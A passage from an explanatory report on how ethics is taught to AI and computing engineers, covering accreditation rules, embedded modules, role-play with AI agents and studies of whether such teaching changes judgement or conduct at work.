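Engineers also disagree about values, and sometimes a value they share leads them to opposite priorities. Baum gives the example of the belief that all human lives matter equally. It leads some people to oppose racial bias in today's AI, and others to treat that bias as minor compared with catastrophes that might affect the far larger number of people who could live in the future. Teaching students to value equality would therefore not settle which problem they should work on.

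A course could avoid taking sides by teaching only the values engineers need whatever their politics. People on both sides can agree that nobody should invent a test result, conceal a known fault or punish a colleague for reporting one. These values cover most of what the argument from cooperation requires. They don't settle whether an engineer's company should be building the system at all. A course can teach students to reason carefully about that question, but its teachers can't claim to have the answer.

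### Is it the engineer's job?

Baum describes AI researchers who see their role as advancing the science and technology of AI, and regard its effects on society as somebody else's job. Science funding can encourage this attitude. The US National Science Foundation judges proposals on both intellectual merit and broader impacts, but scientists often treat broader impacts as less important.

Engineers can have reasons other than selfishness for this attitude. A specialist in training algorithms may know little about labour markets or medicine, and nobody elected her to decide what is good for society. Other people have that job, including regulators and company lawyers. An engineer who enforced her own moral opinions through the software she wrote could do real damage.

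Baum answers that researchers are not above the law or morality and that everyone has a responsibility to help society. He acknowledges that not everyone accepts this, and he doesn't defend it at length. A narrower reply, which is harder to reject, is that dividing up the work is reasonable only if the people who decide about social effects have the information they need. The engineer often has it first. Even if she leaves the decision to them, she owes them an accurate account of what the system does. If she knows that nobody is making the decision, or that the person in charge is ignoring the evidence, she can't so easily say that it is someone else's job.

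The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues placed most of the responsibility on developers and governments. Over three rounds, they rated from 1 to 5 how responsible seven kinds of actor were for dealing with each of 24 risks. The survey was a Delphi study, so the experts answered anonymously and could revise their answers after seeing one another's ratings and reasons.

Developers of general-purpose AI received a median rating of 4 or 5 for nearly every risk, and governments, regulators and standards bodies did for most risks. Members of the public affected by AI mostly received 2 or 3, although the experts considered them among the most vulnerable. One expert explained the developers' high rating by saying "they decide the model design".

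Saeri and colleagues, like Krueger, think developers have too little incentive to be cautious, and they conclude that voluntary action won't be enough. But this is their interpretation of the ratings, and they did not ask the experts which remedies would work. The panel may also have been more worried than most specialists, since some members had volunteered and each rated risks in their own field.

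The seven actors included AI users and the affected public, but those on the side that builds AI were kinds of developer and provider, not individual engineers. So the high rating for developers doesn't show how responsibility divides among a chief executive, a head of safety and a junior programmer.

The rating also combined an actor's obligation to address a risk, its ability to do so and its part in causing the harm. These can easily differ for an engineer, who may be the person best able to recognise a fault but have no power to stop the release.

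## How is ethics taught to the people who build AI?

Most people who build AI studied computer science or engineering, so any formal ethics training they had was probably part of their degree. In the United States, a non-profit called ABET accredits such degrees. It states what graduates must be able to do and lets each university decide how to teach it.

### What a degree has to include

ABET's *Criteria for Accrediting Computing Programs, 2026* requires graduates to be able to "make informed judgments in computing practice based on legal and ethical principles", and requires their courses to cover the effects of computing on individuals, organisations and society. ABET's *Criteria for Accrediting Engineering Programs* (2025) requires engineering students to learn to consider public health, safety and welfare in their designs. It sets a minimum of 30 credit hours for mathematics and science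 and 45 for engineering topics, but none for ethics. A university could comply with a full course or a few lectures, as long as it checks that students reach the required standard. Accreditation is also voluntary, and some leading computer science departments don't have it.

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a society of computer scientists, publishes a recommended curriculum with partner organisations about once a decade. In the current one, ACM (2024) lists 270 hours of classroom teaching that every computer science graduate should receive. Of these, 18 cover society, ethics and the profession. Another 12 cover AI, including three on applications and social impact.

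ACM's *Introduction to Knowledge Model* (2024) puts a typical course at about 40 hours of teaching, so the 18 hours would fill less than half of one. They would take up roughly 3% to 6% of the computing teaching in a degree with 8 to 16 computing courses. The true share is a little higher because the curriculum also includes ethics topics in most of the technical subjects. Amruth Kumar, who co-chaired the project, wanted to make ethics "unavoidable" (Hurley, 2024, *Why Prof. Amruth Kumar wants to make ethics 'unavoidable' in computer science*).

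Many universities still let computer science students graduate without studying ethics. *Do I Have to Take This Class?*, a review of 250 computer science degrees around the world, found that almost half of the universities offered no course on computing ethics. Only a third of the degrees required one, though the reviewers did not count ethics taught inside technical courses. Other researchers counted both separate courses and ethics taught inside technical ones at 100 American programmes, and found that 55% required some ethics. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (2026), a study of job-seeking students in Canada and the United States, found that requirements were more common. Of the universities with several respondents, 56% required a separate ethics course and all but one of the rest had compulsory ethics modules. But the sample depended on which students answered the survey, so these universities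 may not be typical.

Universities are now creating degrees in AI itself. Brodley (2026) found more than 350 undergraduate AI programmes in the United States, including minors and certificates. ABET has drafted criteria for accrediting AI degrees, which would require at least 42 credit hours of AI courses and list "Ethics and responsible AI" as one of seven fundamental topics. CSAB (2026), the lead society for these criteria, reported that ABET's computing commission approved them in July. A final vote is due on 6 November 2026, and the criteria would apply from autumn 2027. The commission has also proposed that every accredited computing degree cover the responsible use of AI, and CSAB expects a decision in autumn 2027.

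### A separate course

The most familiar format is a separate ethics course, which usually lasts a term. Computer science staff teach most of these courses, although a survey of more than 300 educators found that they tended to prefer teams from several disciplines, according to Georgia Tech's *Surveys Show High Demand for Ethics in Computer Science Programs*. Georgia Tech requires its undergraduates to take one ethics course. It used to teach the course in small groups to encourage discussion, but as student numbers grew it switched to a large lecture, with smaller sessions led by teaching assistants.

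Graduate students are less likely to have to take an ethics course. In a second survey, of people who run computing programmes, 72% thought master's students should have to study ethics, but only 46% said their institution required it. This matters because many AI researchers have graduate degrees, and some of them took their first degree in another subject.

In *AI Ethics*, published in Communications of the ACM, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University describes a more ambitious course called "AI and Humanity". He and a social scientist teach it to first-year students from technical subjects and the humanities. They organise it around keywords such as "surveillance", "network" and "equality", which give the two groups a shared vocabulary for discussing how AI affects power in society. Students examine the ethics of particular technologies and write their own visions of the future. The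 course focuses much more on society than on what an engineer should do when a test fails.

Harvard has offered two electives that combine computer science and ethics more fully, with staff from both fields. *Embedded EthiCS* (2018) reports that about 140 to 150 students applied to each in a typical year. Students who choose such a course are probably interested in ethics already, so it may miss those who most need it. A compulsory course avoids this problem. *Starting with DEI and Ethics* (2026) describes a compulsory course for first-year students that involves no programming and spends 6 of its 18 sessions on ethics and diversity.

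The main objection to separate ethics courses is that students may conclude ethics is not part of engineering. *Cultivating Ethical Engineers in the Age of AI and Robotics* (Rea, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) drew on interviews with 18 students at an American technological university. The students agreed that engineers should think about the social effects of their work, but most did not see ethics as a notable part of their education. One complained that more compulsory ethics would cut into the time for learning "what your major is".

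### Ethics inside a technical course

Harvard's Embedded EthiCS programme, which began in 2017, brings philosophers into computer science classes. A philosopher and the course's usual teacher design a module that typically takes one class session. They choose a moral problem that the technical material raises, so students study the two together.

One of Harvard's early modules was part of a course on networks. Its technical topic was how connections between people affect the spread of information, and its moral topic was Facebook, false news and censorship. A module usually starts with a short reading. In class, the philosopher introduces the concepts students need, which for this topic include the value of free speech and the harm false beliefs can do. Students then use them in a debate or group exercise, for example to decide whether a platform should delete a false story, show it to fewer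 people or leave it alone. Afterwards they complete an assignment that applies the same reasoning. They might have to propose a rule for ranking news stories, predict how it would change what people see, and answer the best objection to it.

This takes little time from any one course, but it needs philosophers, whom many universities can't spare for computer science classes. Carnegie Mellon tried a cheaper method, in which graduate students studied the syllabuses of the Robotics Institute's courses and designed an ethics module for each course. Most AI and robotics teachers say privately that they feel unprepared to teach ethics, because they imagine lecturing on Kant. The Carnegie Mellon roboticist thinks they misunderstand the job. An AI expert can explain how face recognition fails and which groups it fails most often, and students can discuss the consequences in small groups. He also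 finds it ironic that some of the same researchers are confident they can build ethics into their machines.

At the Colorado School of Mines, a computer scientist and a specialist in engineering ethics had students run an experiment on whether people would be more polite to a robot, and to other people, if they had to say "Excuse me, Pepper" instead of "Hey Pepper" to get the robot's attention. Some undergraduates briefed the participants while others secretly operated the robot, and graduate students acted as restaurant staff. The class could see that a small design decision might change how people treat each other. The exercise took far more work than a lecture and, in a randomised comparison, produced no overall gain in learning.

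Allegheny College in Pennsylvania has gone further than most colleges by including ethics activities, assignments or labs in every computing course, according to *Society Needs Higher Education to Train Ethical Technologists* (Jumadinova, 2025). Coverage elsewhere has been patchy, and a 2019 study found that only 12% of technical courses on machine learning, the method behind most modern AI, included any ethics.

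### Adding ethics to theory courses

Harvard's programme had placed modules in every major area of undergraduate computer science by 2023 except the theory of computation, the mathematical study of what computers can and can't do. Dougherty (2026), in *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses*, proposed in November 2026 to fill this gap with five connections between standard theory and ethics:

| Topic | What students learn | What the teacher could ask |
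|---|---|---|
| Limits of computation | No method can check every possible program for a given behaviour | Which products promise something that theory rules out? |
| Hard problems | Some problems seem to have no fast solution, which keeps encrypted data safe | Who benefits because this problem is hard, and who suffers? |
| Formal languages | Simple pattern-matching programs can't recognise some patterns | Whose messages will a content filter wrongly block or miss? |
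| Reductions | One problem can be turned into another | What is lost if a company treats hiring as a sorting task? |
| Randomness | Random noise can hide an individual's data in a set of statistics | When does unpredictability make a system fairer or more private? |

The teacher would pause for 10 to 15 minutes after proving a theorem to ask one or two such questions. Four 15-minute pauses would take one hour of a 40-hour course. In homework, students who had turned one problem into another would also comment briefly on what the change left out. At least once a term, they would apply a theorem to a moral problem for a grade.

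Dougherty answers several objections, starting with the complaint that theory is too abstract or free of values. He replies that choosing what to leave out of a model is a moral choice if somebody later uses the model to make decisions about people. He tells teachers with no training in ethics that they only need to ask questions, and he expects students to stay interested if the discussion follows from the theorem they have just proved. He takes the danger of politicising the class more seriously, and suggests grading students on their reasoning instead of their conclusions and asking about decisions they might make as designers. He is least convincing about the lack of time. He points out that other crowded courses have made room for ethics, but this doesn't show that theory students would lose nothing important.

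Dougherty also overstates the first connection when he concludes that guarantees about aligned AI "can never be total". The theorem rules out a single method that works for all programs, but engineers can still prove that a particular program behaves as it should, especially if they wrote it to be easy to check. A teacher who repeated his conclusion could lead students to dismiss a useful kind of safety research.

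Dougherty acknowledges that he defends his position with arguments rather than data. He knows of no test of whether discussing ethics in a theory course helps students reason better about it in later technical courses.

### Studying disasters

Engineering teachers have long used case studies of failures, often in a single class and without help from a philosopher. A standard case for programmers is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave massive overdoses to at least six patients between 1985 and 1987. Earlier models had physical safeguards against overdoses, but the manufacturer relied on software in the Therac-25. After an overdose at a hospital in Texas, the manufacturer said it knew of no similar accidents, although there had already been several. The hospital's physicist and the machine's operator eventually reproduced the fault themselves by entering the treatment settings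 very quickly.

Students typically trace who knew what at each stage and what that person could have done about it. From a case like this they learn a technical lesson and a moral one together, and they see that two persistent people can find a fault the manufacturer missed. But students already know the story ends badly, so they aren't in the position of an engineer who has an odd test result and doesn't know whether it matters. Critics also worry that teachers rely too much on rare, extreme disasters, which may lead students to think ethics has little to do with ordinary work.

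### Role-play with AI agents

Role-play lets students face a decision before they know how it turns out. But each group needs a skilled leader, so it is difficult to offer to hundreds of students. In *Ethics Training Agents* (September 2026), Seo, Jang and colleagues tried to solve this with language models. In their system, three students and three AI agents hold a typed discussion, and a fourth agent manages the speaking order, keeps time and summarises the ideas.

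The agents play students with different moral outlooks. One studies social welfare and worries about people whom others might leave out, one studies philosophy and stresses duties, and one studies engineering and looks for practical solutions. In a trial with 45 undergraduates in South Korea, everybody acted as the designers of a contact lens that records whatever its wearer sees. The discussion had four stages of 10 to 15 minutes each:

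1. The group listed the people the lens could affect, including those who would never wear it.
2. Each participant received a role, a value such as privacy and an attitude to the product, and wrote one or two imaginary reviews of the lens from that point of view.
3. The group picked out the most serious problems in the reviews.
4. The group proposed solutions, which could be changes to the design or new policies.

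Students liked hearing concerns that a group of engineers might have missed. One wondered whether the welfare student would be satisfied with his answer. But the agents were too agreeable, and rarely argued back unless a student said something outrageous, such as that engineers don't have to care about ethics. The students rated one another's contributions above those of all three agents, and some wanted to hear the reasons behind the agents' opinions. Seo and colleagues used GPT-4o, now an old model, and a newer one might argue better. Even so, engineers who practise only with polite partners get no practice in disagreeing with a manager.

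### Programmes aimed at character

A few programmes attempt ethical formation, which takes much longer. The engineering department at Wake Forest University in North Carolina, which opened in 2017, includes character education in courses throughout its four-year degree. Engineering staff teach it with help from scholars of character. In 2021, Michael Lamb, who leads the university's wider character programme, and two colleagues described seven methods for developing character. These include practising a virtue until it becomes a habit, reflecting on personal experience and studying people one admires. Students also learn how circumstances such as time pressure can change their behaviour, as happened in the experiment on hurried seminary students.

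ACM's curriculum includes a much weaker version of this idea. ACM asks teachers to encourage "professional dispositions", which it defines as values, beliefs and attitudes that produce desirable behaviour at work. It suggests eight for describing a task, including being adaptable, meticulous and persistent. The list leaves out honesty and courage, so an engineer could have all eight dispositions and still hide a fault from her customers.

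### What trainee safety researchers study

Many people enter technical safety research through short programmes outside the universities. One of the best known is ARENA, an intensive course in London for people who want to become safety engineers. The curriculum it published in 2024 had chapters on the basics of neural networks, interpretability, reinforcement learning and evaluations, but none on ethics. BlueDot Impact, a non-profit that teaches online, offered an alignment course the same year. Its topics included human feedback, scalable oversight and interpretability, and the course ended with how participants could contribute to the field.

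The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation in San Francisco, included ethics in its 2024 textbook and online course, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*. Students learn about fairness, wellbeing and what to do when they are unsure which moral theory is right. Most of this concerns the values that AI systems should follow. It could help a researcher choose a goal for a model, but it offers much less guidance on what to do if her employer ignores her results.

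A syllabus doesn't show everything that participants learn. People often apply to these programmes because they are worried about AI, and they may pick up professional norms from their mentors. The programmes seem to assume that participants already have the right motives and mainly need skills. That may be true of most participants, but motives can weaken once someone has a well-paid job at a company racing against its competitors.

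### Training at work

Some large companies also teach ethics to their staff. Google said in 2018 that more than 100 employees had tried a course based on materials from an ethics centre at Santa Clara University. Microsoft reported that in 2023, 99% of its employees completed a compulsory course that included responsible AI, but this figure, like Google's, measures only participation.

The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, required companies that provide or use AI systems to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had "a sufficient level of AI literacy". This requirement took effect in February 2025, but that November the European Commission proposed requiring governments and the Commission to encourage such training instead. The Act defines AI literacy as the skills and knowledge people need to use AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible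 harms. A company could teach all of this without discussing engineers' moral obligations to people they don't know.

Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for the most capable general-purpose models also promise to promote a healthy "risk culture". The code's examples include leaders who set the right tone and staff who feel able to question decisions, which are conditions that a course alone can't create.

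China comes closer to requiring ethics teaching. Under rules that took effect in December 2023, organisations whose AI research touches on ethically sensitive areas must set up an ethics review committee, whose tasks include organising ethics training for researchers. Separate rules for generative AI, also from 2023, require companies to train the people who label their data, partly to make them more aware of the law.

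### Compliance and the single right answer

Critics complain that much ethics teaching is really about compliance. Seo and colleagues cite research which found that courses often present moral problems as if each had one correct answer, so students get little practice in weighing different values or forming their own views. Rea and colleagues add that departments sometimes insert a discussion of ethics into a course mainly to satisfy ABET, whether or not anyone has planned it well. Grading can make this worse, because students who see no value in an ethics exercise tend to write whatever will earn the marks, according to research that Dougherty cites.

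When reasonable people disagree about a question, such as what a hospital's AI assistant should tell a patient, a teacher who marks one answer as correct is teaching students to guess the teacher's opinion. But some questions have a right answer. An engineer shouldn't invent a test result, and a course that treated this as an open debate would be worse than one that taught the rule. Students need to learn to tell which kind of question they are facing, and a list of rules can't teach them that.

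Rea and colleagues worry that even good reasoning about invented cases may not lead to good conduct. They think engineers mostly need to notice moral questions that nobody has labelled as moral, in work that looks purely technical. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* points out that nearly every graduate has to decide whom to work for, and that few courses prepare them for this decision.

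## Does teaching ethics change what engineers judge and do?

An ethics course can make AI safer only if it eventually changes what engineers do at work, such as leading them to run an extra test or report a fault. Researchers have rarely measured whether it does. They have usually asked students how interested or confident they felt, often soon after the class, because surveys are cheap and graduates are hard to follow into their jobs.

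### Interest and confidence

Harvard tried out its ethics modules in 14 courses in 2017 and 2018, and students filled in a short survey after each session. According to *Embedded EthiCS*, more than 80% of students in every course found the session interesting. In all but two courses, more than 80% said they would like to learn more about ethics in later computer science classes.

This is good evidence against the idea that programmers can't stand ethics. But Harvard published no scores from before the sessions or from students who missed them, so the results don't show that the teaching increased interest. Interest is also a poor guide to behaviour. The Harvard teachers had noticed that even students committed to ethical reasoning forgot about it once they had a technical design to work on.

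Researchers at the University of Toronto went further by including a comparison group. In 2021, 217 students in a programming course took two modules on the conflict between privacy and public health in COVID-19 contact tracing. The comparison group was 624 students in a different programming course without the modules. Before and after, both groups answered six questions about their interest in ethical issues and their confidence in dealing with them. According to Somerset's *Notes on 'Embedding Ethics in Computer Science Courses'*, the average score, out of a maximum of 42, rose from 28.1 to 32.4 in the group with modules and from 27.9 to 28.2 in the comparison group.

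The difference is about 0.6 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely scores vary), which is a lot for two modules. The researchers didn't assign students to the groups at random, and the taught group had fewer women, but the groups started with almost the same scores.

The Toronto team's next study, summarised on the University of Toronto's *Publications and Presentations* page, suggests that a few modules spread over a degree may be enough to keep attitudes positive. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* adds that the gain from a first module appeared again in new courses, but students who had several modules in one term gained no extra confidence. Scores fell between terms, and later modules brought them back to their earlier level.

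Students may need occasional reminders, in which case engineers would need them after graduation too. Or the survey may mostly measure students' mood after a good class. The scores don't distinguish between these explanations, but both are reasons to doubt that teaching ethics once at university has an effect that lasts for a career.

The Toronto researchers also asked students about their work placements, and some said the modules had helped them recognise and handle ethical problems there. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Embedded Ethics Education Initiative* page quotes one student who paid for accessibility features that nobody had asked for, and another who became more careful with personal data. However, the students were describing their own behaviour, and the university chose which comments to publish.

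### People who have already taken an ethics course

Another approach is to compare people who have taken an ethics course with people who haven't. In *Validation of the Critical Reflection and Agency in Computing Index* (2025), Padiyath, Fiesler and colleagues tested a questionnaire on computing students and professionals in the United States. In the second of two surveys, which had 464 usable responses, they also asked whether respondents had completed a course in computing ethics or professionalism.

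Those who had taken a course scored higher on measures of "personal effectiveness", which includes feeling able to uphold ethical conduct and speak up about it (β = .30), and "system responsiveness", the belief that workplaces listen to ethical concerns (β = .27). Here β is a standardised measure of how strongly two things are associated after adjusting for age, gender, ethnicity and whether the person is still a student. Because people either had or hadn't taken a course, a β of .30 means a gap of at least 0.6 standard deviations between the two groups.

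That is a sizeable gap, but it is a correlation. Someone who already enjoys arguing about ethics is more likely to choose an ethics course, and might have scored just as high without it. Universities that require such a course may differ from others in many ways. Having once raised a concern successfully could have made an engineer more confident, and she might also remember her ethics course better. The survey question put a term-long course and a brief one on professionalism in the same category.

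A higher score also may not always be better. System responsiveness is a belief about employers that may be false, so a course could raise this score by making students too trusting.

Padiyath and colleagues also found that people who had taken an ethics course were more likely to agree with statements such as "With enough resources, computing technologies can solve any problem" (β = .17). The researchers suggest that courses may be presenting ethical problems as puzzles with technical answers. The result may also reflect some people's tendency to agree with survey statements more readily than others do. Either way, these courses don't seem to have made their students more sceptical of technical fixes.

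Among 132 people who had noticed an ethical problem at work, those who said they had acted on it scored modestly higher on both scales (β = .16 and .21). These results rely on people's own accounts of what they had done.

### Concern for the public during a degree

The rest of an engineering degree may weaken the effect of a short ethics module. The sociologist Erin Cech followed engineering students at four American colleges and reported in *Culture of Disengagement in Engineering Education?* (2014) that their concern for public welfare fell during their studies. They came to care less about their professional and ethical responsibilities, the consequences of technology, how people use machines, and social consciousness, which included wanting to help others.

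In an earlier paper from the same project, *Trained to Disengage?*, Cech (2010) analysed 245 students who started at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the University of Massachusetts, Smith College or Olin College in 2003. The students rated, from 1 to 5, how important various things were to a successful career. Between the first and third years, the average rating for understanding the consequences of technology fell from 4.39 to 3.94, while the average for professional and ethical responsibilities fell only from 4.31 to 4.19. So most students still thought both mattered, but less than before.

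Cech attributes the decline partly to what the colleges emphasised. First-year students rated the importance of mathematics and science to their programme at 3.73 out of 4, compared with 2.81 for ethical and social issues, and students who saw less emphasis on ethics and society tended to care less about the public. She calls this link causal, which is a little too strong, because the same students reported both their own values and their programme's emphasis, and students who are losing interest in ethics may also stop noticing when a lecturer mentions it. She also followed only engineering students, so some of the decline could happen to students in general.

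The concern didn't return when the graduates started work, Cech and Elana Goldenkoff wrote in The Conversation, a website where academics write for the public.

More recent research at Georgia Tech found less change. In *Influences and inhibitors in STEM undergraduate social responsibility development*, Schiff, Lee and colleagues (2025) surveyed 124 students before their first term in 2017 and again near the end of their degrees in 2021. The students' social awareness hardly changed. Their sense of a professional duty to help others fell from 5.65 to 5.43 on a seven-point scale, and salary came to matter more to them in choosing a career. In interviews, students said that attempts to teach social responsibility within their main subject were rare and unpersuasive.

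Students' own reading and conversations with friends had the most positive influence. This may be partly because people who care about social problems read and talk about them more. The period also included the pandemic, which could have changed students' attitudes independently of their degrees.

Better teaching might stop the decline. In *Defining a Successful Engineering Career*, Frye and Streiner (2026) asked 1,675 first-year engineering students in the United States, the Netherlands and China Cech's career questions. Students who had encountered ethics within other courses had about 1.8 times the odds of rating professional and ethical responsibilities higher. A general ethics or philosophy course made no detectable difference. But Frye and Streiner surveyed each student only once, so they couldn't tell whether anyone's views had changed. The student's country was more strongly linked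 to the answers than any kind of ethics teaching was.

Cech's results give some support to both sides of the argument about training. If a degree can make students care less, education does affect values, and a different degree might make them care more. But the influence she describes came from years of seeing what teachers treated as important, and one class session on ethics is unlikely to outweigh that.

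### Moral judgement

Other researchers give people a moral problem and score their answers. This is more relevant to AI safety than asking people how confident they are, because an engineer who misjudges a situation may confidently do the wrong thing.

The largest body of evidence comes from courses in research ethics, which cover topics such as fabricating data and giving proper credit. In 2009, researchers at the University of Oklahoma combined 26 evaluations of ethics courses for scientists in a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies. The average effect was about 0.4 standard deviations, which means the average person who took a course would do better than about 66% of those who didn't. In 2017, the same group published a larger meta-analysis of 106 courses and about 10,000 people, and found that the average effect was nearly 0.5 and that courses had improved since 2000.

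These are respectable gains for a course. However, the averages mix several kinds of outcome, including factual knowledge, which is much easier to teach than judgement. A 2013 comparison of science and engineering students measured these outcomes separately. Both embedded modules and separate courses raised students' ratings of their own moral courage and ability to handle moral problems, but neither improved their moral judgement scores. If that pattern is common, much of the confidence students gain does not reflect better judgement.

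Some courses may even do harm. In a 2010 study, Alison Antes and her colleagues tested 173 people who had taken courses on responsible research at 21 American institutions. The participants' decisions about ethical problems didn't improve overall, and some aspects of their reasoning seemed to get worse.

The length and method of ethics teaching seem to matter. In 1985 the psychologists Andre Schlaefli, James Rest and Stephen Thoma reviewed 55 studies of moral education and found that discussing dilemmas moderately improved people's moral reasoning. Programmes shorter than three weeks were ineffective, which counts against relying on a single session. The 2009 meta-analysis likewise found that the better courses used cases and let people practise. It also found that separate seminars did better than teaching inside existing courses, the opposite of what Frye and Streiner's survey suggests.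 The meta-analysis and the survey measured different things in different people, and neither shows which format a computer science department should choose.

Students can also learn moral theories without using them. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* describes a 2022 study of students on a computing ethics course, who considered cases such as whether to deliver possibly faulty software to meet a deadline. Few of them referred to the theories they had been taught. This makes the theories harder to justify as preparation for work, although people can reach the right answer without mentioning a theory.

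In the experiment on the ACM's code of ethics, software developers answered questions about imaginary cases. That experiment and all these tests are limited because nobody's job depended on the answer and the researchers had already pointed out that there was a problem to solve.

### Choosing an employer

Students look for jobs soon after their courses end, and the decisions they make have real consequences. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* surveyed 129 computer science students and recent graduates. Its main results come from the 90 who were in their fourth year or had just graduated.

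Respondents listed the companies they had applied to and ranked what mattered to them in a job. They then said how they would feel if their work had military uses, invaded people's privacy, damaged the environment or mental health, or helped a company that exploited workers. Those who had applied to a company linked to one of their concerns were told of the conflict and asked to explain it. The design is clever because it compares what people say they value with where they applied to work.

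Participants ranked pay first of six considerations, with an average rank of 2.31, and ethical concerns last, at 5.01. About two-thirds had applied to Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta or Microsoft. Of those shown a conflict between a concern and an application, only 55% said it made them less likely to apply.

Many of them said they needed a job and didn't think they could be selective. Some said the company would simply hire someone else, or that managers and lawmakers were responsible. Others thought the acceptability of the work depended on the team, with selling cloud services to an army more acceptable than designing weapons. About a fifth of those who wouldn't change their minds said the salary and prestige mattered more. One respondent, who was unsure whether to act on the information, wrote that more money "means further compromised morals. Unfortunately".

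The survey can't be used to tell whether the respondents' ethics courses made any difference, because nearly all of them attended universities that taught some ethics, which left no untaught group for comparison. They might have cared even less without the courses. The researchers also looked at the ethics syllabuses of the six universities with the most respondents, and only one explicitly treated students as people who would have moral responsibilities as workers. So the results may be better evidence of what the courses left out than of whether such teaching can work.

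The sample was small, and people who answer unpaid surveys tend to be more socially engaged than average, so students in general may care less than these did. Respondents also underestimated one another's concern. While 30% were concerned or strongly concerned about military uses of their work, they estimated that only 17% of the field was. If Baum is right about social norms, spending five minutes telling students what their classmates think might encourage the worried ones to speak up.

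An engineer's choice of employer is an ambiguous measure of safer AI. Someone who is very worried about AI might refuse to work for a frontier AI company or might join one to work on safety, and either choice could reflect their values. A survey that counts every application to a large company as a moral compromise would misclassify people who apply to work on safety.

### What engineers say they did at work

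The most encouraging evidence for ethics training comes from practising engineers. Cech and the engineering professor Cynthia Finelli surveyed more than 500 of them in the United States for *Learning to prioritize the public good* (2024). Engineers who remembered learning about public welfare in their engineering classes had a better understanding of their duties. They were also more likely to have noticed an ethical issue at work and to have acted on one that concerned them. Training from employers, professional societies or other parts of college had comparatively little effect. Nearly a third of the engineers said they had never had such training.

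Goldenkoff and Cech report that trained engineers were 30% more likely than untrained ones to notice an issue and 52% more likely to take action. These are relative figures. For example, if 20 in every 100 untrained engineers had acted, about 30 in every 100 trained ones would have.

Ten more engineers in every hundred speaking up would be a very good result for a few classes, but either of two things could produce that gap even if the training had no effect. First, Cech and Finelli asked about training that people had received years earlier. An engineer who has since dealt with a dangerous design has a reason to remember the lecture that covered it, while a colleague who never faced such a problem may have forgotten the same lecture. Second, engineers who were interested in public welfare as students may have picked more classes about it.

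In an earlier survey, Cech, Finelli and colleagues (2022) gave each of 120 engineers one of four ethical dilemmas at random. Those with ethics training felt better prepared. They were less likely to call the dilemma irrelevant to their work, to feel uncomfortable about reporting it, or to expect colleagues to respect them less if they did. But the researchers did not assign the training at random, so the same doubts apply.

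Cech's group has also interviewed more than 60 master's students in electrical engineering and computer science. Most were worried about the dangers of AI, but many felt unable to respond to an unethical situation. One asked the interviewer, "Do YOU know who I'm supposed to go to?" A course could fix at least that part of the problem quite easily, if the student's future employer has someone who handles such concerns.

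### Conduct that researchers observed

People who study ethics for a living should show what extensive ethical education can do. In 2009, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel found that specialist ethics books were about 50% more likely to be missing from academic libraries than comparable philosophy books. In 2014, he and Joshua Rust compared 198 ethics professors with other philosophers and with professors in other subjects. They asked about behavior such as voting, giving to charity, keeping in touch with one's mother and answering students' emails, and checked some of the answers against voting records and responses to emails they had sent to the professors.

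The ethicists didn't behave clearly better on any of these issues, though they held stricter opinions about some. For instance, 60% thought regularly eating the meat of mammals was morally bad, compared with 19% of professors outside philosophy. But 37% of the ethicists had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, which was not significantly different from the other groups.

This is limited evidence against the idea that moral knowledge produces moral conduct, because nobody knows how these people would have behaved if they had chosen another field. Most of them also studied ethics to understand difficult questions, which is different from taking a course intended to change what people do.

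Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer then tested teaching directly. In an experiment published in 2020, they assigned 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes to study the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity. Each student read an article, had the option of watching a related video, and took part in a 50-minute discussion. The researchers then obtained 13,642 campus restaurant receipts for 495 of the students, so they didn't have to rely on what students said they ate.

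Before the teaching, 52% of purchases of at least $4.99 contained meat in both groups. Afterwards, the share fell to 45% among students who had studied the ethics of eating meat and stayed at 52% among those who had studied charity. Students in the meat group were also more likely to agree that eating meat from factory farms is unethical (43%, compared with 29% in the charity group).

The team got a similar result in a second study, published in 2021, in which the share fell from 51% to 42%. Half the students also watched a film with footage from factory farms. The film made no detectable difference to their opinions, but meat purchases may have fallen more among those who saw it, so shocking images could explain part of the change in behaviour.

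These experiments show that ordinary ethics teaching can change what people do, at least for a while. Teaching can also have a lasting effect. In another experiment, the economist Andrew Jalil and his colleagues gave students a 50-minute talk about how eating meat affects the climate and health. Over the next three years, these students ate about 9% less meat than those who didn't hear the talk. The talk was mostly about facts, so it isn't a pure test of moral argument.

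Choosing lunch is very different from making decisions at an AI company, however. A student who skips the burger can eat something else without angering anyone, whereas an engineer who holds up a release may annoy her manager and lose a bonus. The students could also change their behaviour without anyone else's cooperation, and they had a new chance every day.

Students in the meat classes studied reasons for one particular action, an approach that might carry over to engineering. Few courses for programmers recommend anything so definite. A class that argued for reporting every failed safety test on the day it happens might change more behaviour than a general introduction to responsible computing, but no published study appears to have tested this on engineers.

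### What a decisive study would need

A convincing study would randomly assign engineering students to an ethics course, follow them for several years and observe what they did at work. None of the studies above did all three.

Random assignment is the easiest to arrange. A university with more applicants than places on an ethics course could allocate the places by lottery and follow everyone who applied. This would avoid comparing keen students with those who never chose ethics, but the results would apply only to people who wanted to take the course. To learn about reluctant students, a department would have to randomise a compulsory course, perhaps by giving some classes a different version.

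The study would also have to be large. Suppose 20% of engineers without the course would report a certain kind of fault, and the course raises this to 25%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual threshold for statistical significance, researchers would need about 1,100 engineers in each group. If the course raised the figure to 30%, they would need about 300 in each group. These numbers assume that whether one engineer reports a fault is unrelated to whether another does. If the researchers assigned whole classes of 50, and classmates behaved even slightly alike (a correlation of 0.02), they would need about twice as many engineers.

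Keeping track of participants over time would be hard. At Georgia Tech, 845 students completed the first survey, but only 124 gave usable answers to both surveys. The follow-up still can't be short, because the gains in Toronto faded between one term and the next.

Observing conduct is the hardest part, because serious faults are rare and companies keep them private. Employers already send staff fake phishing emails to see who clicks. With an employer's agreement, researchers could similarly plant a harmless fault in a routine task and record who reports it. They could make the test more realistic by adding a deadline or a manager who obviously prefers not to know.

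The comparison group should also get useful teaching, such as the same number of hours on testing AI systems. Researchers could then count how many planted faults each group found and how many of those it reported.

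## Would a code, an oath or a licence do more than teaching?

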